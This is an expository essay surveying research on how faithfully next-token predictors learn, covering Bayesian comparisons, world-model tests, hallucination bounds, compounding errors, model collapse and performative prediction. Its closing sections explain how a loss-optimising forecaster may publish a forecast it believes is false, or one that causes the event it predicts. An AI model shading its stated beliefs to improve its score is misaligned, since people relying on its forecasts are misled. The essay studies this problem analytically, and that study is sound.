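Training runs that end with the same test loss can still differ in ways that matter. This problem is usually called underspecification, after *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020). A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many predictors that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere. Reizinger and colleagues' three networks, which completed strings like "abaa" differently, are a small example.

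*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme example. In a version of Connect Four with seven columns of 1,000 slots, play continues until the board is full, and the only illegal move is to drop a disk into a full column. A program that always gives each column a probability of 1/7 outputs a legal move in more than 99% of positions. If the players choose at random among the open columns, its predictions are optimal until a column fills up, which takes most of the game. A test on those positions couldn't distinguish it from a program that counts the disks.

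### Comparing Transformers with the Bayesian answer

The cleanest comparisons use artificial data, for which the best predictions are known exactly. In Agarwal, Dalal and Misra's *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025), each training sequence has its own hidden one-to-one mapping from 20 symbols to 20 symbols. The network sees some of the pairs and predicts the partner of the next symbol. After ten pairs, the correct prediction gives each of the ten remaining partners a probability of 10% and the others zero. There are 2.4 × 10^18 possible mappings and the training data contained only 100,000, so memorising them wouldn't help. A Transformer with 2.7 million parameters came within about a thousandth of a bit of the exact answer.

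In another test by Agarwal and colleagues, accuracy depended on the architecture. The networks were given 16 pairs of symbols and asked for the partner of one symbol. The Transformer was always right. Mamba, a newer design that compresses the past into a fixed-size memory, was right 97.8% of the time. An LSTM was right 0.5% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing.

Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, made the structure harder to find. In one of their sources, each token stands for a pair of symbols that follow separate random processes. The table that assigns tokens to pairs changes with every sequence, so the network has to work out each time which tokens belong together. They measured each predictor's excess loss per token, compared with a predictor that knows the source exactly. After 1,024 tokens, the excess was 0.038 bits for the ideal Bayesian predictor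 and 0.124 bits for a Bayesian predictor that ignores the pairs. For two-layer Transformers it was 0.143 and 0.134 bits in two runs, so they had gained nothing from the hidden structure. For eight-layer Transformers trained on four times as many sequences, it was 0.040 bits. Because depth and training changed together, the experiment can't show whether the two-layer networks did worse because of limited capacity or incomplete optimisation.

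In another test, Feder and Urbanke scrambled the token labels of a simpler source in a way that did not occur in the network's training data. A Bayesian predictor that kept the training prior lost 2.30 bits more per token than one that knew the source, and the Transformer lost 2.31 bits more. The network therefore reproduced even the errors that a wrong prior causes. Most of this extra loss would remain however long the sequence. Feder and Urbanke expect the same of language models. If so, a longer prompt would not correct a false assumption common to all the training data. Their networks had at most 26 million parameters, and they point out that matching the loss doesn't prove that a network computes Bayesian probabilities internally. *Universal priors* (2026) reports similarly close agreement on statistical estimation problems with a known best answer.

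### When the network uses a different prior

In most of these experiments, every training sequence came from a fresh task. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) limited the number of tasks and found that a Transformer's predictions can then reflect a prior that differs from the one in its training data. Each task was a linear rule with eight coefficients. The prompt contained up to 16 noisy examples of the rule, and the network had to predict the next value.

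The choice of prior can change the slope a predictor infers from the same examples. Suppose the training data used only lines with slopes of 1 and 3, and the examples in a prompt come from a line with a slope of 2.2. Given enough examples, the best predictor for the training data will estimate a slope of 3, the nearest in that data, while a predictor whose prior covers every slope will estimate about 2.2.

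With up to about 64 training tasks, the network predicted as if no other tasks existed. It moved away from this gradually as tasks were added, but Raventós and colleagues found a threshold between 2^14 and 2^15 tasks (about 16,000 to 33,000). Below the threshold, more examples per task made the network specialise further in its training tasks, while above it, more examples made the network behave more as if every task were possible. It then solved new tasks about as well as the best method for them, though its training loss was higher than it could have been. It also did better on new tasks than a predictor that blurred neighbouring training tasks together by the best possible amount, so it was not just blurring them.

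This systematic deviation from the best predictor is a failure of faithful loss learning, but a useful one. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) explains it as a trade-off between loss and complexity. One rule that handles every slope is simpler than a list of 30,000 slopes, and the network memorises the list only if the lower loss outweighs the added complexity. Wider networks memorised more, which suggests that complexity is penalised less in them. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) finds two thresholds. One arises because memorising takes longer as tasks are added, while learning the general method takes about as long as before. The other probably arises because the network runs out of room to store the tasks. On either account, the network's predictions for a new task depend on what is easy for it to learn as well as on its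 data.

### Consistency tests on language models

The prior of a large language model is unknown, so Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, used a test that doesn't require it. When the order of the data carries no information, every Bayesian predictor has the martingale property, which means that adding data sampled from its own predictions does not change its later predictions on average. In the coin corpus, the chance of heads after "heads, heads" is 74%. If the next toss is sampled from that prediction, the chance of heads on the following toss is 80% after a sampled heads and 58% after a sampled tails. The average of these, weighted by 74% and 26%, is again 74%.

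Falck and colleagues gave several models, from Llama 2 to GPT-4, the results of 50 simulated coin tosses and had them generate more. Most of the models passed the tests for Bayesian behaviour over 25 generated tosses, with GPT-4 the main exception. Failures were more frequent over 100 tosses. When the data were numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

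Long runs are a harsh test. A model with a 1% chance of going wrong at each step has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 100 steps. The test also assumes that order carries no information, which is true of coin tosses but not of text in general. People write lists of zeros and ones for many reasons, so even a perfect predictor of those lists might fail the test. *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (2025) notes that language models depend on order, and describes a method intended to make their outputs more Bayesian by reducing that dependence and filtering out generated data that break the assumption.

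Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, agree that exact Bayesian behaviour fails, and calculate how much this adds to the loss. They gave Qwen2.5 models 256 symbols from a random source and compared the models' predictions for the next symbol with the exact Bayesian answer, after mixing 1% of a uniform distribution into the models' predictions to rule out infinite losses. With two possible symbols, the excess loss was 0.020 bits for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.011 for the 14-billion one. With four symbols, it was 0.039 and 0.022. The smaller model's excess loss was higher when it continued lists of numbers that followed a noisy linear rule, reaching 0.13 bits with one input variable and 0.32 with two after 100 examples.

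These results are compatible with those of Falck and colleagues, because a model's predictions can depend slightly on an irrelevant order at every step without raising its average loss much. But simple random sources are the easiest to do well on, and the larger losses on numerical data suggest that losses will not be this small on every task.

### Belief states inside the network

A network could match the Bayesian answer without tracking the process behind the data, so some researchers also examine the network's internal activity. In *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024), Shai and colleagues trained a Transformer on tokens from a process with three hidden states. An ideal observer of the tokens assigns a probability to each state. Because the three probabilities add up to one, they correspond to a point in a triangle, and each new token moves the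 point. The points for all possible sequences form a fractal, which can be calculated in advance. Shai and colleagues recorded the vectors that the network's layers pass along and found a two-dimensional projection of these vectors that closely resembled the fractal.

*Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) notes that the same geometry appears in recurrent networks, and describes how attention, which moves information between tokens, could build it in a transformer. These findings are good evidence that networks trained only to predict the next token can hold information about the whole future of a sequence. They do not establish that the network uses all of that information when it predicts, or that a network trained on messier data would hold it.

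### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues tested this by training Transformers on directions for taxi trips in Manhattan, using a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each sequence gave a start and a destination, then a list of turns such as "east" or "north". They trained one network on shortest routes, one on routes that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths, and one on random walks.

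All three networks did very well by the usual measures. Their top-ranked turn was legal almost 100% of the time, and the first network found the shortest route on 97% of new trips. A linear readout of its internal activity identified the current intersection correctly 91% of the time.

Vafa and colleagues then introduced detours. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's choice with the legal turn it had ranked lowest, making sure the destination was still reachable. The table gives the share of trips that followed real streets all the way to the destination.

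| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% of turns | 50% of turns | 75% of turns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shortest routes | 99% | 66% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortest routes, altered street lengths | 96% | 64% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 100% | 100% | 93% | 51% |

They also compared pairs of routes that reach the same intersection on the way to the same destination. The same turns are legal after both routes, so a network with a coherent map should accept the same continuations. On a scale from 0 to 1, the shortest-route network scored 0.10 and the random-walk network 0.50. A map reconstructed from the random-walk network's directions had streets with impossible orientations and flyovers across other streets. Correct directions with random errors added at the same rate produced a much more accurate map, so random errors don't explain the result.

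The detour results are evidence about the coverage of the training data more than about faithful learning. The first network trained on shortest routes, and a trip with a wrong turn is almost never one, so its training data did not contain the contexts in which it failed. The random-walk network trained on far more varied routes and handled detours much better. Vafa and colleagues found the same contrast in the board game Othello, where a network trained on championship games failed at once when they forced unusual moves, while one trained on synthetic games continued almost perfectly. Coverage less easily explains why the random-walk network scored only 0.50 on pairs of routes.

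*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) ran the experiment with 48 layers, because tracking a position takes depth, and found that this improved the results substantially. This applies mainly to the original shortest-route network, which had 12 layers, since the other two already had 48. The paper also removed test trips that required longer planning than those in training, because a network might fail on them even with a good map. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) still uses the benchmark because it exposes impossible routes that are hard to detect by checking one step at a time.

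### Orbits without Newton's law

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues later asked whether a network that predicts the positions of planets has learned the law of gravitation. They trained a Transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated sequences, each from a different solar system. On new systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

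Vafa and colleagues then trained the network further, on a small number of examples, to output the force on a planet. Newton's law makes this force proportional to the product of the planet's and the sun's masses, divided by the square of the distance between them. The network's answers were poor. The researchers used a program to search for a formula that fit these answers for each of five samples of solar systems, and it found a different formula each time. One was cos(cos(2.19m)), where m is one of the two masses. When they gave a model the true masses, relative positions and velocities instead, the program recovered Newton's law from its answers.

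The test is harder than it looks because the force depends on the planet's mass, and the planet's positions contain almost no information about that mass. The simulated planets did not attract one another, and a light planet's mass barely affects its path around a heavy sun. The sun's slight movement could reveal the mass, but the network's coordinates came in steps of about 0.014 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun, and Jupiter shifts our Sun by only about a third of that. The lack of information about mass can't be the whole explanation, though, because the network did have information about distance, and three of the five formulas don't include distance.

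This prediction task also doesn't require Newton's law. Planets that don't attract one another move in ellipses, which Kepler described before Newton explained them, so a network could predict their positions correctly by continuing each ellipse. Correct predictions are enough for an idealised predictor, but how a network makes them matters when people adapt the network to a new task or apply it to systems unlike those in its training data.

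Vafa and colleagues looked for clues to what networks learn instead by taking a network trained to predict Othello moves and training it further to output the board. The boards it produced were often wrong, but they frequently allowed exactly the same next moves as the true board. The network had kept enough of the position to predict the next move and had lost other details. A Transformer can still predict well without representing the full board at any one step, because its input at every move is the whole game so far. That would explain the apparent conflict with the belief-state results, which arises because two boards with the same legal moves now can have different ones later.

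### Why a calibrated model states falsehoods

Some facts follow no pattern. For example, nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other people's birthdays. Kalai and colleagues argue that a base model will therefore make false statements, called hallucinations, even if every sentence in its training data is true.

Their proof connects generating statements with classifying them. Imagine a test in which half of the statements are true ones drawn from the training distribution and half are false ones chosen at random. We can use a language model to take this test by accepting a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible wrong answers to the question. Kalai and colleagues prove that

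generation error ≥ 2 × classification error − V/E − δ,

where V is the number of right answers. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the share of training statements above the threshold and the share of the model's own statements above it.

Suppose that people ask a model for birthdays, and that the training data contain the answer to 80% of the questions. Each question has one right answer and 364 wrong ones. The model has learned every date in the data. For the other 20% of questions it has nothing to go on, so it gives each date a probability of 1/365. This is below the threshold of 1/364, so as a classifier it rejects every date for these people, including the true ones. True statements about them make up a fifth of half the test, so the classification error is 10%. The model is calibrated, with δ = 0, because 80% of the true answers and 80% of its own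 answers lie above the threshold. The generation error must therefore be at least

2 × 0.10 − 1/364 = 19.7%.

The actual figure is 0.2 × 364/365, or 19.9%, so the bound is very tight here.

Developers can use a method that goes back to Alan Turing to estimate what share of questions falls outside their data. The share of a sample made up of items seen exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear only once, about 20% of further questions from the same distribution will concern people whose birthdays never appear. Kalai and colleagues prove that a calibrated model's error rate must be at least the share of facts seen once, minus some small corrections. With 100 million training examples, the corrections come to about two percentage points, so the model would be wrong at least 18% of the time. The model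 may well have memorised the facts seen once, because their share is only a guide to how much is missing. An earlier version of the result, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), did not cover prompts or the answer "I don't know".

The model could avoid these errors by saying "I don't know" whenever it lacks the answer, but log loss discourages this because people who write about a birthday usually know the date. If 90% of the relevant texts give a date, log loss favours a model that gives one 90% of the time, whether or not it has learned the right date. Kalai and colleagues show that δ equals the slope of the loss when all the probabilities above the threshold are scaled up or down together. Training should therefore keep δ small, by the argument Nakkiran and colleagues gave for calibration in general. The inequality also means that a model that never errs on such questions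 must be miscalibrated, as is a database that answers a fixed list of questions and declines all others.

How closely this describes real base models depends on how well calibrated they are when they write freely. Kalai and colleagues' evidence is a 2023 chart of GPT-4's calibration on multiple-choice questions, which is a much narrower test. The earlier version of the theory also defines a fact oddly. As *Innovation* (2026) points out, it counts a statement as a fact only if the distribution of documents includes it. By this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would hallucinate whenever it made a true statement that isn't in Wikipedia.

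An idealised predictor would make the same mistakes about birthdays. If its training data didn't contain a person's date of birth, it would correctly give each day a probability of about 1/365, and a date sampled from that distribution would be wrong about 364 times out of 365. A reader could tell from the probabilities, but not from the sampled date alone, that the model had no information about the birthday.

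## What happens when a model is fed its own outputs?

If a model samples a stranger's birthday at random, the date becomes part of its input, and the model predicts the rest of the text as though a person had written that date. Ordinary training doesn't test this, because each prediction follows a prefix that someone else wrote. When the model generates text, its own tokens, including any errors, make up a growing share of the prefix.

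Feeding an idealised predictor its own outputs makes no difference. If we draw each token from the correct conditional distribution, the finished sequences have exactly the probabilities of the training distribution M. A trained model has some excess loss η, so its sequences have slightly different probabilities. By Pinsker's inequality, the chance of any outcome (say, that a text contains a false statement) differs from its chance under M by at most √(0.35η), with η in bits per sequence. For η = 0.01 that is 6 percentage points. But excess loss adds up over a long text, and at η = 10 the bound exceeds 100%, so it is uninformative.

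### Errors that multiply

If a model gets each step right with probability 99.9%, independently of the others, its chance of writing a 1,000-step text without an error is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula to calculate how long a task can be before the chance of success drops to one half. This length is 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step, 693 at 99.9% and about 6,930 at 99.99%, so small gains in accuracy allow much longer tasks.

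The calculation assumes that one error ruins the task. In *Using predictors in corrigible systems*, porby compares a long generation to driving hundreds of kilometres with a map, where a wrong turn does little harm if the driver checks the map again. If a model corrects nine errors out of ten, its chance of finishing 1,000 steps with no uncorrected errors rises from 37% to 90%. porby suggests inserting a special token at intervals and training models to treat it as an instruction to check and correct the preceding text.

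The calculation also assumes that errors are independent, though the 37% strictly requires only that the error rate be 0.1% until the first error. Robotics researchers studied what happens after that error long before language models became common.

### The square of the horizon

In imitation learning, a system learns a task such as steering a car by predicting what an expert would do. Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that the system's errors can compound. Suppose it errs with probability ε in the situations the expert gets into. When it drives by itself for T steps, it can make as many as T²ε mistakes. At each step it has a chance of about ε of leaving the expert's path, and each departure can lead to up to T further mistakes, because the demonstrations contain nothing like the situations that follow.

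*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example by Kääriäinen of this kind of growth. We can picture it as a program that should repeat its first symbol, a 0 or a 1, by copying the previous symbol, with a 0.1% chance of a slip at each step. If it is given the correct previous symbol every time, it makes one mistake in 1,000 steps on average. If it reads its own output instead, it stays wrong after a slip until another slip corrects it, and it makes 284 mistakes in 1,000 steps on average.

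The theorem assumes only that the penalty at each step is between 0 and 1 and that the error rate is measured in the expert's situations. Its bound covers the worst case, in which the learner may be unable to recover from a mistake. Ross and colleagues also prove a bound of uTε, where u is the most that a single mistake can add to the total penalty if the expert takes over afterwards. This bound grows only in proportion to T when mistakes are easy to recover from, but ε must now be the error rate in the situations the learner reaches.

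DAgger, their method for lowering that error rate, lets the learner act, records the situations it reaches, gets the expert's choice of action in each, and retrains the learner on all the data collected so far. They tested it on a racing game and on Super Mario Bros. Applying it to a language model would require people to write good continuations of the model's own flawed drafts.

### When log loss avoids the growth

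Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that the quadratic growth depends partly on the loss. If training counts mistakes, n demonstrations reduce the average error rate per step to order 1/n, however long each demonstration is. With log loss, the chance that the learner departs from the expert anywhere in the task is of order 1/n, so the error rate per step must be smaller on longer tasks. This chance is the same whether the learner or the expert is in control, because both are in the same situation until they first disagree.

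Suppose the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, and the learner chooses among a million candidate policies, one of which is the expert's. With 10,000 demonstrations, Foster and colleagues' bound limits the learner's shortfall relative to the expert to 1.5% of the largest possible total reward, with 99% confidence. The limit is the same whether the task has ten steps or ten thousand.

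The bound depends on the kind of expert, reward and network. The table shows how the number of demonstrations needed grows with the length T. "Shared parameters" means one network handles every step, as in a Transformer.

| | One grade for the whole task | Up to one point per step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consistent expert, shared parameters | No growth | T |
| Consistent expert, separate parameters for each step | T | T² |
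| Variable expert, shared parameters | No growth | T² at worst |

Human writers vary, so language belongs in the last row. In Foster and colleagues' experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the learner did not fall further behind the expert as the task got longer. Their small tests on generated text gave a similar but less clear result.

All three rows assume that the network can represent the expert exactly. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) drop this assumption in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*. They construct cases in which one available model generates sequences very close to the true distribution, but training on log loss picks a different model, whose squared distance from the true distribution is larger by a factor proportional to the sequence length. They prove that any objective that sums a loss over tokens can lead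 to growth of this order. Other methods can avoid it in principle, but under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can remove it entirely for one simple class of models.

This makes representation error more serious for generation than for prediction. It may add little to the loss on human text but still make long outputs go wrong.

### Rising entropy in generated text

Researchers can measure drift by comparing a model's entropy, or uncertainty, on its own text with its loss on human text. Entropy is the average loss the model would have if its own probabilities were correct. For an idealised predictor, this equals the loss on human text. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) reported that GPT-2's entropy per word rose as it generated more text.

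In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) repeated the measurement on base models with up to about 70 billion parameters. The models continued Wikipedia articles, short stories and solutions to programming problems for up to 1,024 tokens. Their loss per token on the human versions stayed flat or fell slightly, while the entropy of their own continuations kept rising.

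Larger models did only slightly better on prose. In the newer model families, the gap was proportional to model size raised to the power of about −0.13 for prose and −0.35 for code. At those rates, reducing the gap tenfold would take a model about 50 million times larger for prose and 700 times larger for code.

Cao and colleagues suggest that rare items cause the drift. A model must give some probability to words and ideas that it saw only once in training, and when it samples one, it has little basis for predicting what follows. Kalai and colleagues used the share of such items to estimate how often a model must hallucinate. In prose this share falls very slowly as the data grow, because more text keeps adding rare items, while in code it falls faster. The predicted rates come close to the measured ones, though the comparison covers only three datasets.

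People keep long generated texts coherent by lowering the temperature, which shifts probability towards the most likely tokens. Cao and colleagues found that this reduces entropy but raises the loss on human text, so it stabilises the text by making the model's probabilities less accurate. They prove that a correction can reduce entropy without raising the loss, given an accurate way to predict how uncertain the text after each candidate token would be, but the procedure takes too much computation to use.

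### Continuing one's own mistakes

Sinha and colleagues tested whether errors in a model's input cause it to make more errors. They gave models a list of words, each with a number, and then named one word per turn for the model to add to a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best in this test, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of 15 correct turns in a row. They then edited the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers. The more errors the record contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Models with over 200 billion parameters were almost perfect when the record had no errors, but errors in the record still made them worse. Sinha and colleagues also report the effect on three agent benchmarks, including one on web shopping.

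A correct predictor would do some of this too. Suppose that 99% of transcripts come from careful authors, who err on 1% of steps, and the rest come from careless authors, who err on half. The chance of an error on the first step is 1.5%. If one occurs, the chance that the author is careless rises to 34%, and the chance of an error on the next step rises to 17%. An idealised predictor that sampled an error would therefore often make more.

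Over many transcripts, an idealised predictor would make no more errors than the authors did. Each error makes further errors more likely, each correct step makes them less likely, and the two effects cancel on average. This is the martingale property that Falck and colleagues tested. In a trained model that adds errors of its own, the effects no longer cancel, because each extra error shifts its predictions towards what a careless author would write.

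The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that reinforcement learning had trained to reason in writing before answering. They were just as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest this is because the training rewards success instead of likely continuations, and because the reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers. Deleting the earlier turns helped the ordinary models too. When models had to add many numbers in a single turn, DeepSeek-V3 failed beyond six without written reasoning, while GPT-5, which reasons first, managed 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy.

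For factual writing, *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) found that the share of unsupported claims on one set of questions rose over the course of a long answer. It went from 63% to about 72% for a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters, and from 11% to about 28% for one with 32 billion. The larger model's share was much lower at both the start and the end, although Chakrabarti emphasizes the relative increases, 14% and 153%, and concludes that bigger models are less reliable.

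Unsupported claims also came in runs. In the smallest model, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be unsupported after an unsupported claim as after a supported one. In an 8-billion-parameter model, it was 1.71 times as likely. Difficult topics could produce such runs without any feedback, so Chakrabarti also looked only at answers that contained both supported and unsupported claims, and the pattern remained.

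Chakrabarti then intervened during generation wherever a model diverged sharply from a stronger one, reducing the probability of tokens on which the two models' disagreement was unusually far from its average. Unsupported claims in the rest of the answer fell by 35% to 74%, which supports a causal effect, although some of the gain may come from the stronger model's knowledge. Chakrabarti also tested a common hallucination detector that samples several answers and checks whether their meanings agree. Its scores were about 30% lower for unsupported claims that came after another unsupported claim than for the first in a run, so it is weakest where errors have begun to accumulate.

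### Training on generated text

Generated text also ends up on the web, where developers collect data for later models. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) studied models each trained on the output of the one before. They call the result model collapse. The models first lose the rare events in the tails of the original distribution, and after enough generations they bear little resemblance to it.

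Sampling alone can cause collapse. Suppose each generation trains on 1,000 documents and perfectly reproduces their frequencies. If a topic's true share is one in a thousand, there is a 37% chance that the first model's training documents include none about it. In that case the model never generates any, so no later model can learn the topic. A topic with a share of one half typically fluctuates by about 16 documents per generation, which leaves it far from zero.

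In this process, each topic's expected share stays the same from one generation to the next, but a share that reaches zero can't recover. Eventually only one topic remains, and each topic's chance of being the one left equals its original share. Gene variants in a small population behave the same way, so a formula from genetics gives the time scale. With 1,000 documents, a topic that starts with a share of one in a thousand takes about 16 generations on average to disappear or, very rarely, to become the only one left. A topic that starts with a share of one half takes about 1,400.

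Real networks add errors from limited capacity and imperfect training, which are the other two parts of Li and Teng's excess loss. Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned a 125-million-parameter language model on Wikipedia articles and had it write a continuation for every passage. They trained the next model on those continuations and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When they kept a random 10% of the original data in each round, performance fell only slightly.

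The experiment probably shows a larger effect than sampling would produce. The models generated text with beam search, which looks for a highly probable continuation instead of drawing one at random. Beam search cuts off the tails of the distribution in every generation, even if the model's probabilities are perfect.

### Keeping the original data

In the worst version of this process, each generation's data replace the previous generation's. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) reports that collapse does not occur if developers keep the original data and add the generated data to it.

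To see why, suppose each model estimates the average of its data, and the next model receives an equally large batch of new samples centred on that estimate. If the new batch replaces the old data, the estimate takes a random step of about the same size every time, and after n generations its expected squared error is n times that of the first. If the batches accumulate, the nth batch is only 1/n of the data, so it moves the estimate 1/n as far and adds 1/n² as much squared error. Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds 1.65, the expected squared error stays below 1.65 times that of the first estimate, even though the original data shrink towards zero as a share of the total.

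The final model's error can still be up to 65% higher than the first model's. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) likewise notes that a model trained on accumulated data can do worse than one trained only on real data.

Later theoretical papers examine when this reply holds. Barzilai and Shamir (2025), in *When Models Don't Collapse*, prove that accumulating data prevents collapse for a broad class of statistical models under standard assumptions, even as the share of real data approaches zero. Without some of those assumptions, collapse can be arbitrarily fast even if the original data is kept. *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) studies models that estimate the frequencies of a set of categories. Repeated training can improve their estimates if there is enough fresh real data, but only worsens them if there is none. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026)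 derives an exact boundary between collapse and stability for normally distributed data when each round mixes real and generated samples.

*Context Collapse* (2026) summarises a more alarming theorem, which implies that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop models from improving with scale. The loss at which they stop may still be low. If 99.9% of texts are human, the best predictor for the mixture gives every human text at least 99.9% of its correct probability, so its loss is at most 0.0014 bits per text higher than that of the best predictor for human text alone. A network that can't represent the mixture well may stop improving much earlier.

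Developers who deliberately use synthetic data usually derive it from real text or mix the two. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) describes a dataset of 486 billion tokens, produced by a model rephrasing existing documents, and a pipeline that mixes the results with original web text to prevent collapse. The rephrased documents take their subjects from the web, so whether a rare topic appears doesn't depend on the model happening to sample it.

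### Learning from its own explorations

A model can also train on sequences it has just written. The best predictor then changes as the model changes, whereas with a fixed training set it stays the same throughout training. porby considers fixed data relatively robust for this reason, but expects that developers may let models explore if they run out of data.

porby's worry is that a generated sequence may be the only example from its region of inputs. The lowest loss on that example then comes from giving a probability of 100% to whatever followed. A model that had sampled a wrong continuation there would become more confident in it, and no other example would correct it. porby thinks this could make training unstable and, at worst, leave a hole for an adversary to exploit, and suggests comparing small predictors trained in each way.

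DAgger also trains on situations the learner got itself into, but an expert supplies the right response, so exploration adds correct examples where the data were sparse. A model that trains on its raw output supplies both the situation and the response. In arithmetic, formal proofs and some programming, a computer can check the response in place of an expert, and porby proposes generating large amounts of data checked this way. The checks remove wrong answers, but they don't show how often people would have written each of the right ones.

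## What should a predictor say when its prediction changes the outcome?

A model that trains on its own writing changes its data, and a forecast that people read can likewise change the event it predicts. If a newspaper predicts that a run on a bank is likely, customers may rush to withdraw their money and cause one.

Learning the loss faithfully and training on a universal distribution don't settle what a model should predict when its prediction changes the outcome. The training data can't include a bank whose customers had read this model's forecast, because the model didn't exist yet, though they may describe thousands of past bank runs and the forecasts that preceded them. Collecting such cases later wouldn't be enough either, because several different forecasts might each come true if the model made it.

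### A forecast that causes a bank run

Suppose that a published forecast above 50% alarms customers enough to make a run 90% likely, and that after any other forecast a run is 10% likely. A forecast of 90% is then correct, and so is a forecast of 10%. Each would be perfectly calibrated over many such banks, and each has an expected log loss of

−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.47 bits.

The loss rules out other answers. A forecast of 30%, for example, leaves the chance of a run at 10% and has an expected loss of 0.64 bits. But forecasts of 10% and 90% have the same expected loss, although nine times as many banks suffer runs with a forecast of 90%.

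Now suppose that panic is more reliable, so that a forecast above 50% makes a run 99% likely. A forecast of 99% then has an expected loss of 0.08 bits, while a forecast of 10% has 0.47. If developers tried several models on real banks and kept the one with the lowest loss, they would tend to keep one that causes runs. This could happen even if the model had no goal of causing runs, because its forecasts make the outcome easier to predict.

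### Why the best-scoring forecast is usually wrong

Researchers call this situation performative prediction, after a 2020 paper by Perdomo and colleagues on models whose use changes the data that they have to predict. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, adapt the idea to probability forecasts. Let f(p) be the probability of the event after someone publishes the forecast p. A forecast is a fixed point if

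f(p) = p,

which means that it is still correct after people have reacted to it. A forecast is performatively optimal if it has the best expected score once its own influence is counted. It is performatively stable if no other forecast would have scored better on the outcomes that this one produced. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, the stable forecasts are exactly the fixed points.

In the bank example, the optimal forecasts were also fixed points, but only because a small change in either one had no effect on customers. Oesterheld and colleagues mainly show that optimal forecasts are generally not fixed points. Suppose instead that the chance of a run is 20% plus half of the published forecast. The only fixed point is 40%, where the expected log loss is 0.97 bits. But a forecast of 18% makes the chance of a run 29% and has an expected loss of 0.92 bits, the lowest possible. A forecaster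 who cared only about the score would therefore publish 18% while believing that the chance of a run was 29%.

This happens because the loss curve is flat at the true probability, so a small misstatement barely raises the expected loss. Lowering the forecast also makes a run less likely, which makes the outcome less uncertain and lowers the expected loss at a steady rate. Near the fixed point, this decrease is larger than the increase from the misstatement. With two outcomes and log loss, the exceptions are when a small change in the forecast doesn't affect the outcome's probability, and when the fixed point is exactly 50%, where the outcome is as uncertain as it can be. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if the forecast's influence on the outcome is smooth and drawn at random from a broad class, an optimal forecast strictly between 0 and 1 is almost never a fixed point.

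Properness doesn't help here because its definition assumes the true probability is fixed. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that most work on scoring rules assumes that forecasts don't affect events, and that McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in 1956.

The error in an optimal forecast is small if the forecast has little influence on the outcome. When a yes-or-no forecast is scored by squared error, the optimal forecast is off by at most the strength of the influence times its distance from 50%. If raising the forecast by one point never moves the true probability by more than a tenth of a point, an optimal forecast of 10% is off by at most four points. Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated forecasts over five outcomes with randomly chosen influences, many of them strong, and found that errors above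 5 to 10% were common.

### Can a better scoring rule fix this?

If there are two outcomes and we know a limit on how strongly the forecast affects the event, there is in principle a proper scoring rule under which every optimal forecast is as close to the truth as we like. But the rule that Oesterheld and colleagues construct makes accuracy exponentially more important near some probabilities than near others, so a model trained on it might predict well around two thirds and badly around one half. They prove that any rule with the same guarantee has this defect.

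With three or more possible outcomes, no proper scoring rule can rule out error in the prediction. When the prediction has only a small influence on the outcome, the possible error grows at least in proportion to that influence. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, so the remedy for two outcomes doesn't apply to ordinary next-token training.

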